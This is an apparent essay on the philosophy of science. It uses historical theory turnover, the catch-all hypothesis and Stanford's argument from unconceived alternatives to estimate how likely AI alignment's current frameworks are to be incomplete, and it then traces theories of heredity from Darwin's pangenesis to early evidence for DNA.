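# Theory turnover in young sciences as a reference class for AI alignment

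## What theory turnover is and why it matters for alignment

Theory turnover is the replacement of a field's leading theories or frameworks over time. Since 1700, physicists have held that light consists of particles, then that it is a wave, and then that it comes in photons, which share some features of both. Philosophers of science study such episodes because they bear on how much we should trust current theories. These episodes also bear on AI alignment, the research effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

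Alignment researchers work within several different frameworks. A framework is a set of concepts, assumptions and methods that researchers use to define the problem and decide what would count as solving it. In one framework, an advanced AI is an agent that pursues a goal, and researchers ask how to specify a goal that is safe to pursue. In another, researchers start from neural networks as companies now train them and ask which kinds of training produce behaviour that holds up in new situations. If every leading framework could be wrong, how much probability should a careful person reserve for an answer that nobody has proposed?

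A funder who sees a 5 percent chance that current alignment frameworks will be replaced will spend nearly the whole budget on them, while one who sees a 50 percent chance has reason to pay people to look for others. At 50 percent, a developer whose case for releasing a system depends on one framework being right can be at most 50 percent confident in that case. Students of optics argued about what light is from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century without settling the question, and little harm came of it. Alignment researchers may not have that long, because companies already deploy the systems whose behaviour the theory has to explain.

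### Kuhn's sequence

The usual vocabulary for theory turnover comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that science develops through a sequence of stages, rather than by accumulating facts and laws one at a time. His account of eighteenth-century electrical research shows how the sequence begins.

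In the first half of that century, he wrote, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of electricity by friction as basic, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, and still others thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Each group explained some effects well and had trouble with the rest. Because they had no common belief to build on, every author started again from the foundations and wrote as much to argue against the other schools as to describe nature.

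Some researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, and their attempts led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar works, an achievement that nearly everyone in the field could accept. That success did more than any other argument to win them over to his theory, though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn called this kind of achievement a paradigm. It has to be impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to work on. "Framework" is a looser term, since each rival school had a framework before the field had a paradigm.

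Kuhn called research under a paradigm normal science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* follows him in comparing it to solving crosswords or chess problems, because the researcher expects to find a solution and expects success to depend mainly on her own ability. She is not testing the guiding theory, and she ignores or explains away results that don't fit it (anomalies) if she can. But some anomalies undermine the work itself, for instance by casting doubt on an instrument that everyone relies on. When enough of these accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis. If a rival then replaces the paradigm, that is a revolution. Kuhn thought no rule could determine when to replace a paradigm or which rival to choose, but he did think a replacement must keep much of the old paradigm's problem-solving power, even if it loses some of the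 old explanations.

A field is preparadigmatic before it has its first paradigm, when schools compete and no shared model achievement guides the work. Kuhn described the study of heat before Joseph Black this way, and chemistry before Robert Boyle and Herman Boerhaave. He thought that the study of heredity had only recently acquired a paradigm and that parts of social science perhaps still had none. Whether alignment is preparadigmatic is disputed, but people often describe it that way, according to Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from a group that works on agent foundations, a branch of alignment largely concerned with finding definitions. Dovetail says that researchers roughly agree on which phenomena and problems need a theory, but lack an agreed set of concepts and methods for making progress on them.

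Kuhn observed that a field's first paradigm usually comes from the triumph of a school that already existed, so calling a field "preparadigmatic" doesn't by itself show that the answer is missing. Franklin's theory of electricity, for example, grew out of the fluid school. Someone who bet before Franklin that one of the current schools would win could fairly claim to have been right, and so could someone who bet that nobody had yet written down the winning theory. The probability that the answer hasn't been proposed therefore depends on whether "the answer" means a broad approach or a worked-out theory, and anyone who quotes a figure ought to specify which.

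### The catch-all

Philosophers use the term "catch-all" for the hypothesis that every theory proposed so far is false. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a paper on how scientists should regard their best theories, credits this definition to the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, who gave it in 1970. The statistician George Barnard had already explained why some such hypothesis is necessary, in remarks first published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only over a complete set of possibilities, and he thought nobody could ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a given set of data.

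Suppose a field has three theories, A, B and C, with illustrative probabilities of 40, 25 and 15 percent. The remaining 20 percent is the catch-all, the probability that the right theory is one nobody has thought of. If an experiment refutes C and has no bearing on anything else, A, B and the catch-all share C's 15 points in proportion to their probabilities. A rises to about 47 percent, B to 29 and the catch-all to 24. Refuting C has therefore made it somewhat more probable that the right theory is still unknown. If somebody then proposes a fourth theory, D, its probability would most naturally come from the catch-all.

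The catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", is harder to test than a theory that makes definite predictions, because it includes both theories that predict a given result and theories that predict its absence. Observations therefore do little to lower its probability directly, so a person's starting probability matters a good deal. The history of science is one of the few sources for estimating that starting probability.

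### Stanford's argument

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, argues from history that today's theories probably have "unconceived alternatives", serious theories that fit the current evidence but that nobody has thought of yet. Past scientists, he claims, repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later displaced their own, even though the evidence they already had also strongly supported those theories, and present scientists are probably in the same position. *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) gave an early version of the argument, and his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* developed it with detailed cases from theories of heredity. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, illustrates the pattern with mechanics, where Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's,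 and Newton's to the theories of contemporary physics.

Stanford's argument is against reasoning by elimination. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, illustrates such reasoning with a murder in a secluded manor. There are five suspects and the evidence clears four, so the fifth is the killer. This is good reasoning if the list of suspects is complete. Scientists often argue in the same way, by ruling out every rival theory but one. Stanford objects that they have a poor record of listing all the rivals on remote subjects, such as what matter is made of or the Earth's distant past.

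An older argument, the pessimistic induction, holds that successful present theories are probably false because successful past theories turned out to be false. One objection is that some present theories are far more precise and predict far more than their predecessors did. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that his own argument generalizes about scientists rather than theories, and that it is much less plausible that today's scientists are more imaginative than the most ingenious of their predecessors.

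Critics have raised several objections to the argument, some more relevant to alignment than others. Magnus asks what a physicist in 1785 should have made of special relativity, had someone proposed it. Relativistic effects show up only at speeds far higher than those of any moving object physicists could then observe, so no observation of the day could have counted against the theory. Even so, it would have been a sceptical fancy by the standards of 1785, and Magnus concludes that it was compatible with the evidence but not as well confirmed by it as the accepted theory. That seems right, but it only shows that the physicists were reasonable. Their list of theories still lacked the right one, which is what matters for judging whether alignment's list is complete.

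The cathedral paper raises a more fundamental objection, that Stanford's cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when they exist. The cases do not show that such alternatives exist now. To justify a high catch-all probability in a particular field, we therefore need more than the historical record. We also need a reason from the field itself to think that its present list is incomplete.

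Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber, two other philosophers of science, have suggested that modern scientific communities may cover the possibilities better than earlier ones, even if no individual does, because they are larger and share information faster. In his 2015 paper, Stanford argues that modern communities cover them less well, because gentleman amateurs could pursue any odd idea they liked, whereas professionals depend on colleagues for jobs and, since the Second World War, on peer review for grants. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments higher than fictitious studies of unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence. The experiment measures how reviewers treat unorthodox ideas that someone has already had, not how many ideas scientists have failed to think of. I don't think this evidence settles which side is right.

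Stanford also had well-confirmed theories in mind. Alignment researchers have not narrowed their candidate theories to one, and none of their frameworks has nearly as much support as Newton's mechanics had in 1785. Weaker evidence leaves room for more alternatives, so it is easier to believe that their list of candidates is incomplete.

### The choice of a reference class

To make a numerical estimate for alignment from past failures, we have to choose which failures to count. A reference class is the group of past cases whose frequencies supply the estimate for a new case. Choosing one is difficult because any new case belongs to many groups at once.

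Suppose a woman wants to know the chance that a new restaurant on her street will close within a year. In this invented example, 20 percent of all new restaurants in the country close that quickly, compared with 10 percent of those whose owner has already run a successful one. The last three restaurants at the same address all closed within a year. The new restaurant belongs to all three groups, and the figures don't determine which one she should use. The group at the same address is the closest match but has only three members, and the national group includes many very different businesses.

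Alignment has the same problem. It could be grouped with the sciences in general, with mature sciences, or with engineering projects. The case for grouping it with young sciences is that they share the features that seem to matter most here. Their researchers disagree about fundamentals, and no shared achievement has yet narrowed the range of approaches. Turnover rates from mature physics would describe theories that have already passed a kind of testing that alignment frameworks have not.

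However, the reference class has two weaknesses. Historians mostly write about young sciences that matured, so fields that never found a good theory are likely to be underrepresented. Alignment is also partly engineering, and an engineering problem can have several workable solutions, whereas a question about nature has one true answer. If alignment has several solutions, at least one is more likely to be on the list already.

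The evidence comes from six bodies of research. Heredity comes first because Kuhn named it as a late developer and Stanford built much of his case on it. The research on continental drift is clearly dated, so we can check which theories geologists were considering at a given time. Psychology is relevant because Kuhn left the status of the social sciences open, and because psychologists, like alignment researchers, study systems whose inner workings they can observe only in part. Alignment takes its subject matter from AI. Deep learning theory, the attempt to explain why large neural networks work as well as they do, concerns the systems that alignment researchers want to steer. Alignment's own history is short, but it is the only one of the six records that can be applied to alignment without an analogy.

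## From a record of replaced theories to a probability that the right one is missing

A historical record can help set the starting probability of the catch-all, the hypothesis that the right theory is not among those considered. Updating that probability with Bayes' theorem requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, which nobody knows how to calculate.

### Bayes' theorem with a catch-all

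Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. For each hypothesis, we multiply its prior (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood (the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true). Dividing that product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior, the hypothesis's probability after the evidence. With theories A, B and C, a catch-all K and evidence E, the posterior of the catch-all is:

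P(K | E) = P(K) P(E | K) / [P(A) P(E | A) + P(B) P(E | B) + P(C) P(E | C) + P(K) P(E | K)]

Here is an example with illustrative numbers.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.188 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.063 |
| Catch-all | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.375 |

Theory A nearly doubles its probability. The catch-all barely moves and ends level with A.

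Researchers can work out the likelihoods for A, B and C because those theories make predictions. They can only guess the likelihood for the catch-all, which covers theories that nobody has written down, and different guesses lead to different probabilities from the same experiment. If they guess 0.1 instead of 0.3, the catch-all's probability falls to 0.17 and A's ends at 0.50. If they guess 0.6, the catch-all's probability rises to 0.55 and A's ends at 0.27.

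The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), called the question of what this likelihood is "utterly intractable", because answering it would require predicting the future history of science. He proposed comparing only the theories on the list. In the example, A ends up twice as probable as B and six times as probable as C, whatever we guess for the catch-all. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that this kind of comparison has no obvious connection with truth. A could be the best of three false theories. Someone deciding whether to pay for a search for a fourth theory needs the probability that the right theory is missing from the list, which Salmon's method does not provide.

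Ruling out rivals doesn't solve the problem either. If we start again from the original priors and experiments refute B and C without affecting the catch-all, A rises to 0.2 out of 0.6, or one third. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* shows more generally that refuting every other theory can't raise the best one above about one half if the catch-all is as probable as the best theory.

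### When someone thinks of a new theory

Ordinary Bayesian updating works on a fixed list of hypotheses. A theory that isn't on the list effectively has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) propose an extension they call open-minded Bayesianism, and explain it with a story about a food inspector.

The inspector tests five dishes for Salmonella to find out whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. Each dish has a 1 percent chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20 percent chance if it is careless. All five test positive. If those are the only two hypotheses and she gives them equal priors, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about 3 times in 10,000,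 so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the same five results make contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

In the model, the old catch-all's prior is split between the new theory and a smaller catch-all. The researcher then works out how probable the new theory makes the evidence she already has. The ratios among the older theories' probabilities don't change. Suppose that in the earlier example someone proposes a theory D, which takes 0.1 of the catch-all's 0.4 and gives the old evidence a likelihood of 0.9. Keeping 0.3 as the likelihood for the rest of the catch-all implies that our earlier guess for the whole was too low. D and the smaller catch-all now have posteriors of about 0.24 each, and A drops from 0.375 to 0.32 without any new experiment.

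The inspector's story also shows how a result can be evidence for the catch-all. If a result is very improbable under every theory on the list, we have reason to suspect that the list is incomplete, although we can't tell from the result by how much.

Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to give the catch-all a definite prior, since there is no theory behind it that they could compare with others. They accept that their model therefore gives a researcher only probabilities that assume the truth is among the theories she is considering. Leaving the prior indefinite also lets them avoid a worry raised by the philosopher John Earman, that each new theory uses up some of the catch-all's probability until later ones start with hardly any. Anyone who fixes a number, such as 0.4, has to address that worry. The cathedral paper suggests, however, that discovering a better theory nobody had thought of may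 be a reason to raise the catch-all's probability, because it is one more example of an incomplete list. So it seems better to estimate that probability again from the whole record after each discovery than to let it keep shrinking.

### Four kinds of replacement

Some of the replacements in a historical record had nothing to do with an incomplete list. Before counting anything, we need to sort them.

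In a known-rival replacement, a leading theory gives way to a competitor that someone had already proposed while the old theory led. Christiaan Huygens published a wave theory of light in 1690, but most physicists of the next century preferred particles. The wave theory won in the early nineteenth century, which showed that those physicists had the winning approach available but ranked it too low.

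A replacement is unconceived if nobody had proposed the successor while the old theory was dominant. The replacement of Newton's mechanics by special relativity is an example, since no physicist in 1785 had proposed special relativity. Any probability it deserved then could only have been part of the catch-all, the probability that the right theory is one nobody has proposed.

An object-change replacement happens because the thing the framework described has changed. For example, a planner's model might predict a town's traffic well until the town opens a railway. She then needs a new model, but the old one may have been right about the town before the railway.

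The last kind is fading, in which a theory loses its followers although nobody has refuted it or produced a better one. That leaves no successor to look for on the old list.

Only unconceived replacements are direct evidence for a large catch-all. Known-rival replacements also belong in the count, as evidence against one, because in those cases the list did contain the successor. Object changes and fading may matter to someone planning a research budget, but they don't show whether the list was complete, so counting them would distort the estimate of how often lists are incomplete.

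Some cases are hard to classify. The wave theory that won in the nineteenth century differed from Huygens's in important details, so physicists of 1750 had the right approach among their options but not the worked-out theory. Such a case needs two entries, one for the approach and one for the theory. The record also needs a standard for what counts as a proposal. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, counts only fully developed theories. By that standard, the ancient Greeks who dismissed Democritus's idea of atoms did not misrank modern atomic theory. This seems sensible, since almost any successor theory was preceded by some vague version of it.

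### Estimating the share of unconceived successors

The simplest estimate is the share of replaced leading theories whose successor was unconceived. Suppose this happened in 6 of 10 cases. A raw share of 0.6 from so few cases is unreliable, so statisticians usually combine the data with a Beta prior, a distribution that represents uncertainty about a proportion. A flat Beta prior treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary case of each outcome, so u unconceived successors in n cases give a mean of (u + 1)/(n + 2). Here the mean is 7/12, or about 0.58, and the true share has a 95 percent probability of lying between about 0.31 and 0.83.

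If we think other sciences are only a partial guide to the field we care about, we can count each outside case as half a case, so 6 unconceived successors in 10 cases become 3 in 5. Suppose the field's own record adds 2 in 5. The total is then 5 in 10, and the mean is 6/12, or 0.50. The mean would be 0.43 if we ignored the outside cases and 0.53 if we counted them in full, so the choice of weight makes only a modest difference here. It would matter much more if the two records disagreed sharply.

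Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends the same kind of inference for a different quantity, the chance that a new theory will predict successfully. He argues that unless we know something special about the new theory, we should treat it as a random pick from its field and base our expectations on the field's track record. He is answering the philosopher Florian Boge, who had asked why the fair success of some weather forecasters in ancient Greece should make us expect the same of a new one just because she also talks about the weather. Nyström replies that a critic has to identify a specific difference between the new case and the old ones, because the mere possibility of a difference isn't enough. Such differences are easy to identify for alignment (it is partly engineering, for instance), and a weight below one crudely allows for them.

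Nyström concedes that counting is difficult. People disagree about what counts as a theory and where a field ends, and small samples leave a lot to personal judgement. He thinks a rough range is often good enough. It probably is for a funder, who would spend differently at 5 percent than at 50, but about the same at 50 as at 58.

A more serious problem is that the estimate uses only theories that fell. Ruhmkorff's objection to Stanford, that past failures to notice alternatives don't show that any exist now, also applies here. The share of unconceived successors describes only what usually happens when a theory falls, so to get the probability of the catch-all, we have to multiply that share by the probability that the leading theory is wrong. If that probability is 0.8, the estimate drops from 0.58 to about 0.46. The correction is small for a young field, where nobody has much confidence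 in the leading theory, and large for a mature one.

Counting only immediate successors can also create a bias in the other direction, by making past lists of theories look more complete than they were. Physicists in 1750 had the next theory of light on their list, so the case counts as a replacement by a known rival. But their list didn't include photons, so by today's standards it was incomplete.

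Ruhmkorff also points out that in a series of theories about a single phenomenon, all but the latest are bound to look false today. He concludes that the effective size of such a sample is one. Ten replacements spread over ten fields are therefore much better evidence than ten in a row from one field. A long series of failures can even support the current theory. If only seven plausible theories exist and six have failed, the seventh is probably right. Past failures support a high probability that the right theory is missing only if many plausible theories are still to be found, and a list of failures doesn't show how many there are.

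### Why a replacement rate gives a different number

A record can also give a yearly rate of replacement. If five replacements occurred in 50 framework-years, where a framework-year is one framework leading for one year, the rate is 0.1 per year. At a constant rate r, the chance that a framework still leads after t years is e^(−rt). At 0.1 per year, that chance is about 37 percent after ten years.

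We can't read the 63 percent chance of replacement within ten years as the probability that the right framework is missing. Researchers who switched back and forth between two known theories every ten years would produce the same replacement rate, even if one of those theories was right. Aristotle's mechanics lasted for many centuries, so its replacement rate was very low, although the right theory was missing the whole time. The chance of replacement also depends on how far ahead we look, rising from about 10 percent for one year to 86 percent for twenty, but whether the right framework is on today's list does not.

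If 58 percent of replacements are unconceived, the chance that an unconceived framework takes over within ten years is 0.63 × 0.58, or about 37 percent (the match with the survival figure is a coincidence). This estimate is useful for planning if the rate excludes object changes and fading. But it is not the probability of the catch-all, because the right framework could be missing and stay undiscovered for the next ten years.

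### Which fields the argument applies to

Stanford thinks some lists of possibilities are complete, so he doesn't claim that all scientific reasoning is vulnerable to unconceived alternatives. In the cathedral paper, Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's argument gives us no way to tell which lists are complete. If people are bad at judging whether they have considered every plausible theory, they will also be bad at judging which fields are vulnerable.

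He considers two ways to decide where the argument applies. We could apply it only where the range of possible theories looks open-ended, but in Stanford's own cases scientists felt sure that they had covered the possibilities and were wrong. Or we could apply it to fields where scientists have missed alternatives before, but then it is unclear which theories a past failure casts doubt on. Nineteenth-century biologists failed to think of the right theory of heredity. Does that cast doubt on modern genetics, which is so different from what they believed, or on chemistry?

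Making a list logically complete doesn't help much. Researchers on human origins could say that humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, both in Africa and elsewhere, or not at all, and one of those must be true. But as genetic data came in, the debate turned to how much modern humans had interbred with various archaic populations, and none of the four options was specific enough to test against those data. Alignment researchers could likewise complete their list by adding "some other approach", but they couldn't test that option.

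Ruhmkorff thinks the most promising reply would follow the approach of John Ioannidis, who identified features of medical research that make published findings likely to be wrong, such as small samples and non-randomized trials. We could look for features of scientific practice that were associated with missed alternatives in the past, and check which fields have those features now. Ruhmkorff adds that nobody has done this on the necessary scale, and that anyone sceptical about scientific results in general should also be sceptical about such a study's results.

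The objection weakens Stanford's argument more than it weakens an estimate of the probability that the right theory is missing. Stanford needs to know where his argument applies, because he wants us to withhold belief from some theories and not others, whereas an estimator can give a doubtful comparison a low weight. Also, scientists who thought their list of theories was complete have often been wrong, but that is no reason to distrust researchers who say theirs is incomplete. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the reasons for thinking that alignment's list is incomplete.

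### When a search finds no rival

The evidence so far is how often scientists have missed alternatives in the past. A failed search for alternatives in the present may also be evidence. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that, under certain assumptions, scientists' failure to find a rival to a theory after a long, hard search raises the probability that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations.

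The argument depends on the number of possible alternatives, which nobody knows. The more alternatives there are, the more likely a search is to find one, so a failed search suggests that there are few. The fewer there are, the more likely the existing theory is to be adequate. Dawid and colleagues need only weak versions of these two claims. They also assume that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives, and that the result of a search is evidence about the theory's adequacy only because it is evidence about that number. The argument still works for a sceptic who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain of it.

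The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on how difficult the problem is. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have several alternatives or none. If the problem is easy and a search would miss existing alternatives only 20 percent of the time, a failed search raises the probability that none exist from 0.50 to 0.83. If the problem is hard and a search would miss them 90 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 0.53. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support the idea that the problem is too hard for present science more strongly than it supports the theory.

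Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger's best example is the Higgs particle. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, they recall that physicists had been fairly sure it existed since the mid-1980s, largely because there seemed to be no alternative to the Higgs model, and that experiments at CERN later proved the physicists right. The physicists were confident in the general mechanism rather than in any specific version of it. Their field also had a long series of successful predictions, which Dawid and colleagues treat as a separate reason to think alternatives are scarce.

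van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that non-empirical evidence can support a theory. This matters little here, since anyone who uses the history of science to estimate a catch-all has already accepted evidence about how researchers perform. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, raises a more worrying objection, that the argument makes a significant difference only if we choose implausible priors for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

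That reply doesn't much help alignment researchers, who can't point to a record like that of particle physics. They also can't use the argument for any single framework, because each one has known rivals. They could say that people have searched for frameworks outside the current list and found none. How far this should lower the probability of the catch-all depends on how many people have searched, rather than worked within the frameworks they already had, and on how likely they were to find a missing framework if one existed.

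## Heredity from Darwin to DNA

According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Inheritance*, Charles Darwin had no explanation of how offspring inherit their parents' traits when he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Biologists tried several explanations over the next century. Stanford uses the early ones as his main evidence that scientists fail to think of the right theory, but other writers dispute his account of what biologists believed and which alternatives they had.

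### Pangenesis and the stirp

Darwin published his own explanation, pangenesis, in 1868. He supposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which multiply and collect in the reproductive organs. A new organism grows from the gemmules of both parents. This explained why children resemble their parents, and why traits can skip a generation (some gemmules stay dormant). Darwin also believed that parents often pass on changes they acquired during life, and pangenesis could explain this too, because an altered organ would shed altered gemmules.

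Other biologists admired the theory's scope, but most did not accept it. *Presume It Not*, by Novick and Scholl, describes two critics. George Henry Lewes granted in 1868 that pangenesis brought the facts together better than any earlier attempt, but objected that nobody had shown that gemmules existed or could do what Darwin needed. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino complained that the theory relied on one unknown after another, starting with the gemmules. The theory was also out of date. Hodge (2010), in *The Darwin of pangenesis*, traces it to the early 1840s, when physiologists could still accept that cells form from smaller particles. By the 1860s they held that cells arise only when other cells divide, and no prominent physiologist endorsed the theory.

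Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested pangenesis on rabbits. If gemmules travel in the blood, a rabbit that receives a large transfusion from another kind of rabbit should have some mixed offspring. Galton transfused silver-grey rabbits over three generations and found no sign of mixture. Darwin replied in *Nature* in 1871 that he had never said gemmules travel in the blood. The reply was fair, but it left gemmules without a known route to the reproductive organs.

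Galton then offered a replacement in *A Theory of Heredity* (1875). He called all the hereditary particles in a newly fertilised egg the "stirp", from the Latin for root. In his theory, a few of these particles develop into the body, while the rest stay undeveloped, multiply, and supply the eggs or sperm for the next generation. A daughter's nose resembles her father's because both grew from the same stock of particles, not because his produced hers. Galton kept a minor role for particles shed by the body, to explain the few cases in which an acquired trait seemed to be inherited.

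Stanford (2006) argues in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Darwin never conceived of this kind of theory, in which parent and offspring share a common cause. Darwin took it for granted that the parent's body must produce the child's, and he had trouble with the alternative even after Galton explained it to him. In a letter of November 1875, reprinted in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, Darwin wrote that he could only guess where the two of them differed. He could not work out where, on Galton's theory, all the gemmules in a male's sperm came from. Galton's terminology was partly to blame, but Alfred Russel Wallace, who had independently discovered natural selection, read the same essay of Galton's and thought it a clear improvement on pangenesis.

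George Romanes, a younger biologist who worked with Darwin, gave testimony on the other side. In *An Examination of Weismannism* (1893), he recalled discussing the inheritance of acquired traits with Darwin at length from 1874, then spending more than five years on experiments under Darwin's guidance. He never published the experiments because they all failed. He said Darwin had seen the continuity of the hereditary material as a possible alternative to pangenesis and wanted to rule it out by experiment.

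Romanes was writing almost twenty years after those conversations began, and he wanted to show that British Darwinians had raised the question before Weismann did. Even if his memory was accurate, a person can wonder whether acquired traits are inherited and still not see how a theory could work without gemmules. The letter to Galton suggests that Darwin was in roughly that position. So Stanford is probably right about Darwin, but by 1875 the alternative was in print, and other biologists could understand it.

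### Weismann's germ-plasm

The German zoologist August Weismann reached a similar view in the early 1880s and acknowledged that Gustav Jäger, Moritz Nussbaum and August Rauber had anticipated him. He called the hereditary substance germ-plasm and held that it passes in an unbroken line from one generation's reproductive cells to the next generation's. In his account, the rest of the body develops from the germ-plasm but dies with the individual. Nothing that happens to a blacksmith's arms could therefore affect his children, because his arms contribute nothing to his sperm.

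In *The Germ-Plasm* (1892), Weismann also tried to explain development. He thought liver cells differed from muscle cells because the germ-plasm broke up as the embryo's cells divided, until each cell had only the part it needed. In his theory, reproductive cells kept a complete copy for the next generation.

The restaurant could also have given every cook the whole book and told each one which page to use. That is closer to what biologists now believe, since most cells in the body keep a full set of genes but use different ones. Stanford argues that Weismann believed in the break-up only because he could not think of another way for cells to become different. In Stanford's view, Weismann never imagined that a cell could keep using its germ-plasm without consuming it.

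Weismann's contemporary Hugo de Vries, a Dutch botanist, had a better theory. In 1889 he proposed that every cell nucleus contains all the hereditary units and that most of them stay inactive. He had no good account of what activates them, but the general idea was available before Weismann's book came out.

Experiments on embryos damaged Weismann's break-up theory early. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, though smaller, larva. Weismann could answer by supposing that some cells carry spare germ-plasm, but the next generation disliked such replies. Novick and Scholl quote the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who worried in 1919 that theorists could explain anything if they were free to give hereditary particles any property they liked. Geneticists eventually abandoned the break-up theory but kept Weismann's idea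 of the continuity of the germ-plasm.

### Mendelians and biometricians

In 1900 botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on crossing peas. Mendel had concluded that many traits depend on separate factors, and that an organism carries these factors in pairs and passes on one of each pair at random.

Novick and Scholl explain the reasoning with an example from the geneticist Arend Hagedoorn. A breeder crosses long-haired white rabbits with short-haired coloured ones, and all the offspring have short, coloured hair. She then mates these offspring with long-haired white rabbits. Half of the young are white and half have long hair, and the two traits are distributed independently. If a rabbit's heredity were an undivided whole, long hair and white colour should have stayed together. The result shows that there are at least two separate factors, but not what they are made of or where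 they are.

In Britain, the biometricians, led by Karl Pearson and Raphael Weldon, resisted Mendel's theory. Pence's *The Early History of Chance in Evolution* describes both men as Galton's students. The biometricians measured traits such as height in large numbers of relatives and held that a person inherits something from every ancestor, with a smaller share from each more distant generation. They pointed out that height varies smoothly and doesn't fall into Mendel's distinct classes. William Bateson, who led the Mendelians, thought that the important differences were discrete.

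In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that both sides were right about their own data. If many Mendelian factors each have a small effect on height, height will vary smoothly across the population, and relatives will show the correlations the biometricians had measured. Biologists kept the biometricians' methods but gave up the theory that each ancestor contributes a fixed share.

### Finding the genes

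Meanwhile biologists had begun to suspect that Mendel's factors were on the chromosomes, threadlike structures in the cell nucleus. In 1902 Theodor Boveri studied sea urchin eggs that two sperm had fertilised, and found that embryos with an abnormal mix of chromosomes developed abnormally, which suggested that different chromosomes do different things. Walter Sutton, who worked on grasshoppers, noticed that chromosomes come in pairs that separate when eggs and sperm form, just as Mendel's factors do.

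Morgan was not persuaded by the match, though it looks overwhelming in hindsight. In 1910 he objected that paired chromosomes might mix before they separate, which would make it hard to explain how the factors separate cleanly. He also pointed out that if chromosomes carry the factors, traits should be inherited in a few large groups, one for each chromosome, and he saw no evidence of this.

Frans Janssens's observations of chromosomes exchanging segments, published in 1909, suggested an answer. Two genes on the same chromosome would usually be inherited together, but an exchange between them would sometimes separate them. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant realised that genes farther apart would be separated more often. In 1913 he used the frequency of separation as a measure of distance and placed six fruit fly genes in order along one chromosome. Fruit flies breed quickly, so Morgan's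 group could count enough offspring to measure these frequencies.

Another member of the group, Calvin Bridges, supplied the evidence that convinced most geneticists. Female fruit flies have two X chromosomes and males have one, which they get from their mothers. When a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white ones. But a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons red. Bridges proposed that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so some eggs receive both and others neither. A daughter from an egg with both would get her eye colour from her mother, and a son from an egg with neither would get his from his father.

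Bridges then looked at the exceptional daughters' cells under a microscope and found the extra chromosome. The exceptional flies had the same parents as the normal ones and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, so no other part of the egg or sperm could have carried the trait.

### From protein to DNA

Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA, and until the 1940s most biologists thought that genes were made of protein. Proteins vary enormously, whereas DNA appeared to be a repetitive chain of four units. Daniel Mazia and Lucena Jaeger seemed to confirm the protein theory in 1939, when they found that chromosomes kept their structure after treatment with enzymes that attack nucleic acids but lost it after treatment with one that digests protein. Their experiment showed that protein holds a chromosome together, but it did not test which molecule carries heredity.

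The evidence against proteins came from bacteria that cause pneumonia. In 1928 Frederick Griffith injected mice with a live harmless strain and a dead virulent one, and some of the harmless bacteria turned into the virulent kind. He guessed that a protein was responsible. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that the substance causing this change appeared to be DNA.

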